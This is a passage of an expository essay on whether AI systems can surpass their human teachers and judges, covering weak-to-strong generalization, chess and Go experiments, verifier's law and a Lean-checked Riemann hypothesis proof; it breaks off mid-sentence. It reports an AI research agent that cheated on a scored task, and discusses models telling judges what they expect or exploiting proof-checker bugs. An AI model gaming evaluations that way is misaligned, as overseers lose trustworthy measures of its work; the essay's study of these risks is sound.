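Six kilobytes is too little to hold the English language, let alone medicine or programming, so GPT-3 must have learned most of what InstructGPT could do from its original training text. The comparisons mostly selected among abilities it already had. Leike similarly describes language models as "preloaded" with much of humanity's knowledge, and thinks InstructGPT's training drew out abilities that were not very hard to reach. This is a problem for anyone who hopes a modest number of human opinions will teach a language model something quite unlike what it can already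 do.

A system can still surpass its judges when they give it little information. Picking the best of a million candidates takes only about 20 bits, however good the best one is. Feedback can also help a system learn something it couldn't do before. The robot couldn't do a backflip before training, and the 900 human comparisons used to teach it carried at most 113 bytes. Its own trials in the simulator supplied far more information than the person did. Limited feedback is a bigger obstacle when the goal takes a lot of explaining, such as everything a client wants from a 200-module program.

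### Qualities the judge doesn't know about

Extra time and a better memory do little to help a judge who doesn't know what to look for. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, illustrates this with things in his house, such as a keyboard, a water bottle and a refrigerator. He expects that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a fault that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. But he didn't know about the fault when he bought the product, so it didn't affect his choice. The manufacturer therefore had no reason to spend money on fixing it and did better by improving something that buyers notice.

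Wentworth thinks the same will happen when people hand research on AI alignment to AI systems. He expects the work to have important flaws that aren't obvious, because the people commissioning it don't know what to pay attention to. He presents this as his main disagreement with Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments. As Wentworth reads him, Christiano thinks that checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth thinks there is about zero chance that Christiano is basically right about this.

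In the discussion below the essay, Wentworth gives harder cases. A client who receives a large piece of code from a contractor wants to know whether it does the job and has no security holes. Software can prove such things, but the client first has to state exactly what the code should do, which can be as much work as writing it. Choosing a refrigerator is harder still. Even if an AI supplied a mathematical proof that one model was best for him, Wentworth couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about what he values.

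The evidence from household products is thin, because Wentworth reports what he expects deep research to find, not the results of a survey. He accepts that testing this would take a lot of work, since somebody would have to investigate many products in depth. The product he and Christiano have argued about most is the portable air conditioner. One commenter reports the opposite experience, saying that learning more about popular products mostly turns up clever features they hadn't known about. The commenter also points out that almost anything could be better with enough effort. A buyer with little time only needs to choose something that improves their life.

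Another problem is that work can have a quality that no one rewards. A model might write secure code because it learned from programmers who cared about security, even if its judges can't recognise secure code. Wentworth's argument is strongest when the unnoticed quality takes effort that could instead go into something the judges reward. A model that cut corners on security to make its program look better would then score higher.

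### Notes, tools and other people

People have long found ways around their memory limits. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan mention a man who, after a year of practice, could repeat about 80 digits by arranging familiar chunks into larger groups. An experienced engineer similarly thinks of 20 modules as "the payment system". This works as long as the label covers what matters, but "the payment system" would leave out the confusion between cents and dollars, along with every other detail.

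Notes and tools preserve details that a person would forget. An engineer can search for every place where a program reads a price, or run a test that issues a refund and checks the amount. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) similarly proposes that scientists doing research with AI keep a map of their questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes, with links to show which depend on which. If an assumption turned out to be wrong, they could find every claim that needed another look without having to hold the whole project in mind.

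Celik and Al-Hashimi propose this because they think AI already produces work faster than experts can check it. Their example is more than 700 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released together, some of which it later revised or withdrew. An AI could draw most of the map, but they want people to confirm the links and decide what counts as checked. The map would save people a lot of remembering and searching, but they would still have to do much of the checking.

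A group can also exceed the limits of one person. If 100 reviewers shared the 19,900 pairs of modules, each would have less than 17 hours of work. They could specialise too, with a security expert looking for holes that the other reviewers don't know about. Buyers benefit similarly from product testers and regulators, which weakens Wentworth's argument wherever somebody knows what to look for and can make others listen. The work of large institutions also weakens the claim about examples, because AI systems learn from operating systems and encyclopedias made by thousands of people, none of whom could have kept the whole thing in mind.

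Dividing the work helps only if the pieces can be judged separately. Halford and colleagues chose statistical interactions because people have to consider all the variables together, and five people who each understood one variable wouldn't obviously do better. Wentworth describes a company where 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is wrong. If each worker independently gets their part right 99% of the time, the product works only 37% of the time. After a failure, finding out who made the mistake could be a large project. Methods that help judges by splitting up the work, or by having AIs debate the doubtful points, face this difficulty.

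A model can also combine things that no single person has read. One trained on industrial chemistry papers and reports about a rare liver disease might notice that a solvent described in the papers could explain the patients' symptoms. People supplied both facts, but nobody had connected them. The claim about examples gives no reason to doubt that a system could do this. The claim about judgements still applies, because a chemist and a doctor may each be unable to assess the other's field. They would have to judge the idea together or test it on patients' blood samples.

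## The view that a learner can surpass the people it learns from

A model that learned from both chemists and doctors might connect a solvent with a liver disease, even if neither group had written down the link. Supporters of the third view consider this an ordinary result of learning from many people, because they think the limit lies in the learner rather than in its teachers.

There are three independent arguments for the view that a learner can surpass the people it learns from. First, a learner can average out the mistakes of the people it copies. Second, predicting what people write can take more ability than writing it. Third, a learner can sometimes work out the right rule from a teacher who applies it badly.

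### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose nine people answer a yes-or-no question. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are, which happens with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{9-k} \approx 0.73$$

Here $\binom{9}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose which $k$ people are right. The majority is therefore right 73% of the time, and with 99 such people the figure is about 98%. These figures assume that people make their mistakes independently. If all nine learned the subject from the same faulty textbook and make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as any one of them. Voting lowers accuracy on questions that mislead most people. If each person has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

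Zhang, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Transcendence* (2024) how a single model can act like such a vote. A model trained to predict chess moves learns how often players choose each move in a given position. Suppose 40% of players find the best move, 30% make one blunder and 30% make another. A model that picks moves at the same rates will also blunder 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position, a model that exactly reproduces the mixture of their moves gets the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best player's score.

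To do better, the model has to favour its likeliest option. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how strongly it does so. Developers usually apply it by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.1, the best move's share in the example rises from 40% to 90%, and close to zero the model plays it every time. Lowering the temperature therefore favors the most common move, as a vote would. This can work even with a single player, if the player knows the right move and makes mistakes at random, because the mistakes will differ from game to game.

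Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on human chess games from Lichess, a website with about a billion of them. They trained three models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The training data contained only the text of each game, with no board, rules or ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, forfeiting any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a level of about 1500, well above any player they had learned from. The 1500 model did not surpass the players it had learned from.

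Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits how weak players tend to lose. They play reasonably until they make one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders.

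Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model failed because the players it learned from were too much alike. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who often makes mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes mistakes. Moves did vary less in the stronger players' games, but the researchers could measure this only in positions that come up often, mainly in openings and endgames. They also had only three models to compare, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

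It also suggests a problem with using this method to beat the best people. The learner would have to average them, and their remaining mistakes may be ones they share. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert. The programs that beat every human at chess used other methods, such as search or self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself.

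People in real groups share some mistakes and not others. Suppose that a common misconception makes everyone wrong on the same quarter of the questions, and that on the rest each person is independently right 80% of the time. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall, and a vote among nine of them is right about 74% of the time, almost the same as in the first example. But adding more voters hardly helps. Even a million can't get past 75%, because they would all still be wrong on the remaining quarter.

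### Combining what different people know

A year later, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, separated averaging from two other ways of surpassing a group. They invented a world of fictional people and places and created simulated experts who wrote about it. In the averaging test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This worked because about 20 experts gave the same correct answer to a typical question, while the other 80 gave many different wrong ones. On a yes-or-no question, those 80 would all have given the same wrong answer and outnumbered the 20 who were right.

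When people share a misconception, a model can still do well by relying on whoever knows the subject. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, so that each scores 60% on an even mix of questions. If both write equally often about both fields, a model that reproduces their answers at the same rates also scores 60%. If nine-tenths of what it reads about each field comes from the person who knows it, the model scores

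$$0.9 \times 90\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 84\%$$

This works without lowering the temperature. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, a model could reach almost perfect accuracy by learning from experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about subjects they didn't know. Real people often do this, so textbooks and journals are more likely to meet the condition than the internet as a whole.

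In the remaining case, no single expert knows the answer, but different experts know the facts needed to work it out. One expert might know which company made a film and another which city the company is in, so neither alone could say which city the film came from. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer, then tested it on two-step questions that needed two experts. It answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When the model wrote out the intermediate step before answering, it got more than 60% right.

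This is a smaller version of the solvent and liver disease example, but the researchers' questions specified which two facts to connect. A scientist would first have to notice that the facts belonged together, which is the difficult part. Abreu and colleagues also say that their framework doesn't cover what they call skill discovery. Their results are good evidence that a model can know more than any one of its teachers, but they provide little evidence about whether it could invent a method that none of its teachers had.

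### Predicting text and writing it

Language models learn most of what they know by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in text that people wrote. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that a model can keep learning from this training after it becomes as capable as the writers, because predicting a person may require more intelligence than that person has.

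One of his examples is a list of numbers with their prime factors. Someone who writes "3,233 = 53 × 61" can choose 53 and 61 first and multiply them. A model predicting the text from left to right has to find the factors of 3,233, which is much harder than multiplying when the numbers are large. Similarly, a scientist writing a results section only has to report what the experiment found, but a model has to anticipate the finding to predict the section well. Other texts took people hours or days to write, but the model has to predict each word with a small, fixed amount of computation.

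Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to human mistakes. Training teaches a model to predict them, and someone who can predict your mistakes may understand the subject better than you do. An actor can play you convincingly, errors included, without being as error-prone as you are.

In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano agreed that such a model would become much smarter than people if it kept improving at prediction. But he doubted that we can learn much about actual models from the difficulty of perfect prediction. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play is extraordinarily hard because it requires breaking the encryption. A program that wins a third of the time hasn't begun to break it, so you learn nothing interesting about that program from the difficulty of perfect play.

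Christiano thought it more important to ask where a model's useful abilities come from. A model could predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. He expected the second method to be the most useful way to apply models to most economically important tasks. If he is right, human thinking could matter a great deal for a long time, even though it sets no final limit on what models can do.

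In the LessWrong discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that the easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the thinking that led to it. Training doesn't push a model to build a better theory of the subject if the human one predicts the text just as well. Yudkowsky explained that he had meant only to rebut the claim that a system trained on human text can't get smarter than the text. That argument seems right, since better predictions still improve a model's score after it passes human level, but it doesn't show how much further a given model will get.

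A model that predicts well may also have more ability than its output shows. If it continues a weak player's chess game accurately, it will play weak moves. One commenter imagined a future model that predicts the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. The model would need a brilliant understanding of chess, but it would play like Carlsen and lose to the chess engine Stockfish. Another commenter suggested training a model on game records that name the winner before listing the moves, then asking it for a game that White wins. Nobody in the exchange tested this.

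### Testing people at next-word prediction

There is direct evidence that models can predict text better than people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess each next token in passages of web text before seeing it. Over 18,530 guesses, people were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same kind of text, and a model less than a thousandth of its size beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took them roughly five hours, and they were still right only 26% to 32% of the time.

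Some of the gap comes from the test's format, because people aren't used to text split into fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, the gap shrank considerably.

They also tried to measure how well people judge probabilities. They showed 54 people two candidate tokens, asked how likely each was to be the real one, and used the answers to estimate people's perplexity, a measure of uncertainty. A perplexity of 20 means that a predictor is as unsure as someone choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. People again did worse than small language models, but this result is less reliable because participants could choose from only 11 probabilities and some found the scoring hard to understand. An earlier forum version of the study, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, notes that the result also conflicts with a classic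 estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who found people to be better predictors. Shannon's two subjects may have been more able or more practised.

The experiment is relevant to the idea that people pass on their memory limits through their examples. Shlegeris and colleagues suggest that predicting web text sometimes takes more knowledge than a person can remember. The models learned only from human writing but did not have this limit. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also suggests that stored knowledge may explain part of the models' advantage, and adds that a good predictor may still plan poorly.

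Good prediction also doesn't guarantee good writing. In 2022, people still wrote more coherent text than GPT-2, even though GPT-2 predicted text better than they did. A writer needs only one sensible way to continue, while a predictor has to weigh all the likely ones, including trivial choices of wording. So models had surpassed everyone at a task that few people had practised and that has little value in itself.

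A later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the question of how far pure prediction could go "academic in 2024", since by then developers were also using RLHF, machine-generated data and other kinds of training. The paper's argument still matters for judging what the prediction stage contributes.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Good students sometimes outdo a mediocre teacher because they grasp what the teacher was trying to convey. Burns and colleagues tested whether AI models can do the same, using small models in place of human teachers. They first trained a small model on correct answers to a task. The small model then labelled new examples, making many mistakes, and they trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find the best performance it could reach on the task.

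They measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had learned from correct answers scores 1.

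The results varied a lot by task. On 22 sets of language questions, on topics such as common sense and sentiment, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. Training a series of models, each teaching one a little larger than itself, improved the chess results.

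Students did worst at predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, usually recovering about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%. Reward models are trained to make this prediction, so the method was weakest on the task closest to how developers use human judgements. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further advances.

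They also improved the results on the language questions. Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it departs from the teacher's label, so they added a term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the teacher disagreed. With GPT-4 as the student and a GPT-2-level teacher, this typically raised the share recovered to nearly 80%.

It makes sense that a student could surpass its teacher by trusting itself, because the teacher, like InstructGPT's human judges, was mostly drawing out abilities the student already had. This is also the experiment's main limitation, because the student's original training text contained plenty of human work at least as good as the ceiling. Burns and colleagues warn that abilities beyond anything people have written down may be harder to draw out.

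### Later tests

Researchers have since studied when a student can outperform its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. A student that always agreed with its teacher could not outperform it. The paper also identifies two important obstacles, a poor teacher and too much training on the teacher's labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports good results from letting the student decide when it needs those labels. However, the teachers and students in that paper differed only in size, and future students might also reason or plan in ways their teachers can't.

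In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better training methods. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the student had four billion, and the task was to predict which chat answer people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The Claude agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

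The agents' methods mostly drew on what the student had already learned. One estimated how unreliable the teacher was on different kinds of examples and gave more weight to the student's predictions where the teacher was less reliable. Another kept only the half of the teacher's labels that best matched how the student grouped similar examples.

The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring, so some of the 97% may reflect methods that happened to suit this one dataset. Results on other datasets are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding. The runner-up recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues attribute this failure to the method's heavy reliance on the student's initial opinions, which were much poorer on code. This supports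 the view that the limit lies in the learner, but it also means that the method works worst on the subjects the student knows least about.

Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' better methods to Claude Sonnet 4 at production scale and gained only half a percentage point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. They think this was partly because they used a crude way of reading the model's own preferences, and they tried only one method. Still, a result on a four-billion-parameter model may not carry over to the systems people use.

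One of the agents also cheated. It noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Anthropic disqualified the entry, but this kind of averaging still did better than the weak teacher's instruction.

### Copying the teacher's mistakes

A strong student risks learning its teacher's errors along with the task. Suppose a teacher marks 30% of answers wrongly. If the mistakes are scattered, no simple rule reproduces them, and the student does best by learning the true standard. But if they all come from one habit, such as preferring longer answers, that habit is a simple rule that a capable student can learn perfectly. In early experiments, Burns and colleagues found that students did better when the teacher's errors were harder to imitate.

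With unlimited training data, a student that simply fitted its teacher's labels would copy the teacher exactly and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this. When a student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen all the examples once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language questions and about 5 on the preference task, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

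Larger student models copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues caution that this may not hold for human errors. Their student models had not specifically learned how a small language model goes wrong, but a future model will have learned a great deal about how people think. It might easily predict what a human judge would say and give that answer instead of the true one. Human comparisons also contain systematic errors, which a model could learn.

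Teachers and students may also share weaknesses. *CritICL* (2026) compared the mistakes of two models from the Qwen family, one about 50 times the size of the other, and found that they shared seven of their ten most common types of failure. This suggests that models of the same family can't be treated as independent voters and that a student may be unable to correct its teacher's mistakes, although two models can share a type of failure without failing on the same questions.

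### From easy problems to hard ones

People could pass on fewer of their mistakes by judging only work they can judge well. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained a judge on solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3 to assess both the individual steps and the final answer. They then used it to score attempts at problems of every level, including levels 4 and 5, for which it had seen no solutions.

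Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model against a judge trained only on easy problems. The model solved 34.0% of a 500-problem test. The best model of that size trained to imitate solutions from all five difficulty levels solved 31.4%, even though its training included solutions to hard problems. With a 34-billion-parameter model, they used the judge to help choose among 1,024 attempts at each problem and got 52.5% right.

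Some of that second gain did not come from the judge. A 34-billion-parameter model trained only on easy problems solved 24.8% of the test with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer from 256 attempts raised that to 46.0%, because the vote removed scattered mistakes, as it would with a crowd of people. The judge improved on the vote by about six points, but part of that may have come from having four times as many attempts.

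Models of 2026 do far better on problems like these, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between teaching methods remains more relevant. It is probably the most promising of these results for tasks at which nobody is an expert, because people could reliably judge work on the easier versions and the judge could extend those judgements to harder ones. Sun and colleagues mention famous unsolved mathematical problems as an eventual use.

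Some conditions made the experiment easier, though. All 500 problems had known solutions, and the underlying models had already been trained on a lot of mathematics. A level 5 problem also tends to need more steps than a level 2 problem, but many of the steps are of the same kind, so a judge that can check an algebraic step in a short solution can also check it in a longer one. But the judge might not recognise a step that depends on an idea absent from every easy problem, and it might miss a conflict between two distant steps that each look fine.

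Results from chess suggest a limit on how far a language model can extend what it has learned. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that language models play decently in positions like those in their training data but much less reliably in unfamiliar ones, where they also make more illegal moves even though the rules are the same. Letting the models reason for longer helped less as the positions became less familiar.

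## The view that measured results can replace human judges

Supporters of the fourth view, that AI is limited by the supply of measurable tasks, think that where people can measure a result, their skill at judging the work hardly matters. For example, unlike a language model that has only read about chess, a program that plays the game can reach unfamiliar positions and see who wins from them.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) predict that AI agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from experience, meaning the results of their own actions. Silver led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. Their essay extends Sutton's 2019 argument. As The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises it, the biggest advances in AI have come from machines with a lot of computing power and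 little built-in human knowledge.

Silver and Sutton object to human judges mainly because, in RLHF, they usually rate an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert who only reads a cake recipe may give a low rating to an odd-looking one that would have made an excellent cake, and the system then learns to avoid it. If people bake the cake and report how it tastes, the system can learn that the recipe works, even if those people aren't skilled bakers. Silver and Sutton think judging in advance puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on what a system can achieve.

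The complaint seems too strong if it covers all human judgement. The person who taught the robot to do a backflip watched it jump, so they were judging the result. The complaint applies much better to someone who rates a research plan or a business strategy by reading it.

Silver and Sutton also argue that a system trained to copy human reasoning will copy the errors of its time. One trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Physicists in 1725 could not have reached quantum theory by voting, because none of them had the observations it required. Someone first had to run experiments showing that the accepted theory gave wrong answers.

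### Verifier's law

Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes a rule for which tasks AI will master. The easier it is to check a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes only a few seconds.
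- It is possible to check many solutions at the same time.
- The check follows the real quality of a solution as closely as possible.
- The check can rank solutions, so that a slightly better attempt gets a slightly better score.

Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A computer can quickly check that the small hexagons fit without overlapping and rank the attempts by the size of the outer one. Nobody has to know the best arrangement or have a sense of what a good one looks like. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, improves solutions to problems like this by proposing and testing a great many candidates.

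Wei supports the law by pointing out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as he acknowledges, a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. The solved benchmarks show that AI improves quickly at what people can measure, but they are little evidence of how it does elsewhere.

The fifth condition is also harder to meet than the others. If every attempt at a problem fails, a pass-or-fail check gives the system nothing to learn from. Wei suggests averaging the results over many problems, which works when the system can solve some of them. To work on a single unsolved problem, the system first needs easier problems to learn from.

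### Self-play

In some games, a program can supply itself with opponents of the right difficulty. AlphaGo Zero, the program described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), began by playing random moves against itself.

The researchers gave it the rules, including how to score a finished game, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. They also designed its neural network and search method. They gave it no human games or human opinions about moves.

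In each position, the network gives every legal move $a$ a probability $p_a$ and estimates the result as a number $v$ between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. The program then searches through possible continuations, looking hardest at the moves that seem promising. The share of the search that goes to each move, $\pi_a$, is usually a better guide than the network's first guess. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result $z$, which is 1 or −1. Apart from a small term that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large, training minimises

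$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

The first part improves the estimate of who will win. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player won, the penalty is 0.64, compared with 0.01 for an estimate of 0.9. The second part trains the network to predict immediately the moves it previously needed a search to find. The next search starts from these better predictions and finds even better moves. Because the opponent improves at the same rate, the program keeps winning some games and losing others, so it can keep learning from the results.

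After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on the moves of human experts. That network was better at predicting expert moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. AlphaGo Zero learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in its training.

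Even so, a program can beat every human and still have serious weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to look for them in KataGo, a leading Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into blunders, and human experts could learn the same trick. KataGo had learned largely by playing itself, and those games had rarely included the positions where it blundered.

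Self-play is harder to arrange outside games because no rules determine the winner. Researchers have had one model invent problems for another to solve, but the system can learn only from problems whose answers it can check. Yang and colleagues warn that the model that sets problems, the model that solves them and the scoring system may adapt to one another while performance on independent measures stalls or declines.

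### Reading a patient's sex from an eye

Records can provide measured results for a task that nobody knows how to do. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained a model on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. Medical records supplied each patient's sex, so nobody had to judge it from the picture. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the model correctly identified which was which about 97% of the time.

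Eye doctors did not know that a person's sex could be identified from an image of the eye. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance at this task. The researchers then studied which parts of the image a similar model relied on and confirmed five differences between male and female eyes, including longer blood vessels in men. After learning about these differences, the ophthalmologists improved significantly.

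This is a clear case of a system surpassing all its teachers, but the task is unusual because people can't do it from a photograph yet can easily find the answer in the patient's file. The method will work wherever people can get the answer another way. Poplin and colleagues also tried to predict who would have a heart attack or similar event within five years. They had to use patients whose five years had already passed, and the model ranked pairs of patients correctly only about 70% of the time.

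### A proof that nobody had read

There was no record to look up for the Riemann hypothesis. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, published by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that Alpöge's proof consists of 175,187 files, only one of which contained any comments. Written out as an ordinary paper, the proof would fill about 250,000 pages and take 50 years to read at 20 pages a day, 250 days a year.

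Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines of Lean* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year, and that almost all of them are wrong. Yet the day after this Lean proof was released, the Lean community blog announced full confidence in it. Mathematicians didn't have to understand the argument or trust the person who made it.

They could do this because Lean doesn't allow gaps in a proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Each step must follow from earlier steps, from a few standard axioms, or from a theorem that Lean users have already proved. Their shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 such theorems. A small program called the kernel checks every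 step. If a result in one file doesn't fit the way another file uses it, as with the prices in cents and dollars, the check fails no matter how far apart the files are.

The kernel can't determine whether the theorem it checks is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ is a counterexample. Nobody could prove that version, but a misstatement that made the theorem easy to prove would be more dangerous, because an AI might prove it and appear to have proved the famous result.

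Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is a single line. It concerns the zeta function, $\zeta$, which encodes information about the prime numbers, and in ordinary notation it reads

$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\} \text{ and } s \neq 1, \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every complex number $s$, where $\operatorname{Re}(s)$ is its real part. Even this took some care. The statement comes from the project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts how it changed. Loeffler's first version left out the condition that $s$ is not 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Lean had assigned one. If that value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason that had nothing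 to do with prime numbers. It is about −0.977, so the omission turned out to be harmless, but two other mathematicians had to notice the risk.

Alpöge's release proves five related theorems, and a person can read all five statements in about twenty lines. The statement of another recent result, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily conclude that the main theorem had been verified.

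People also had to decide whether to trust the kernel. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI systems became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers in 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. He hasn't seen one do so without being asked. Lean's developers guard against bugs by running several independently written checkers, since two programs are unlikely to contain the same mistake. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound. Sutherland reports that con-leche accepted the Riemann proof in just over three minutes.

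*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes another check, run on computers at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein searched the files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, then ran Lean's kernel and an independent one, which checked almost 1.5 million definitions and theorems. He and Sutherland ran their checks using Claude Code, another version of the AI that had found the proof. Their use of Claude matters less than it might seem, because the checkers are separate programs and dozens of other people also compiled the proof.

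Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines. Volunteers had tried deleting unused code, but that could remove only about 8%. Sernau replaced the definitions with what they stood for, looked for simplifications across the whole argument, then grouped it into definitions again. Some parts needed new mathematics. Jay reports that the shorter version takes an ordinary computer one or two hours to build, while the original took a powerful machine 21 hours. The shorter version might fill 1,300 pages, or about three months' reading at 20 pages a day.

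The rewrite gave people a realistic chance of understanding the theorem, though it did not make the theorem any more certain. No mathematician had read the short version all the way through when it came out. Rubinstein's guide to the original had reached 265 pages by late November and still assumed thirteen intermediate claims.

So a checker can certify work that no human judge could assess. It is harder to know how much of Claude's ability came from training on measured results, because Claude had also learned from a lot of human mathematics, and Alpöge chose the early direction. The form of the proof also helped, because each of its 1.5 million pieces is right or wrong by itself, so an AI writing it can discover a mistake long before finishing the proof.

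### Forecasting

Forecasters get their answers from events. Even a good expert may be bad at predicting elections or wars, and nobody can look at a forecast of 70% and see that it should have been 60%. It is possible to score forecasts anyway. One simple rule, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the probability $p$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is $q$, the average penalty is

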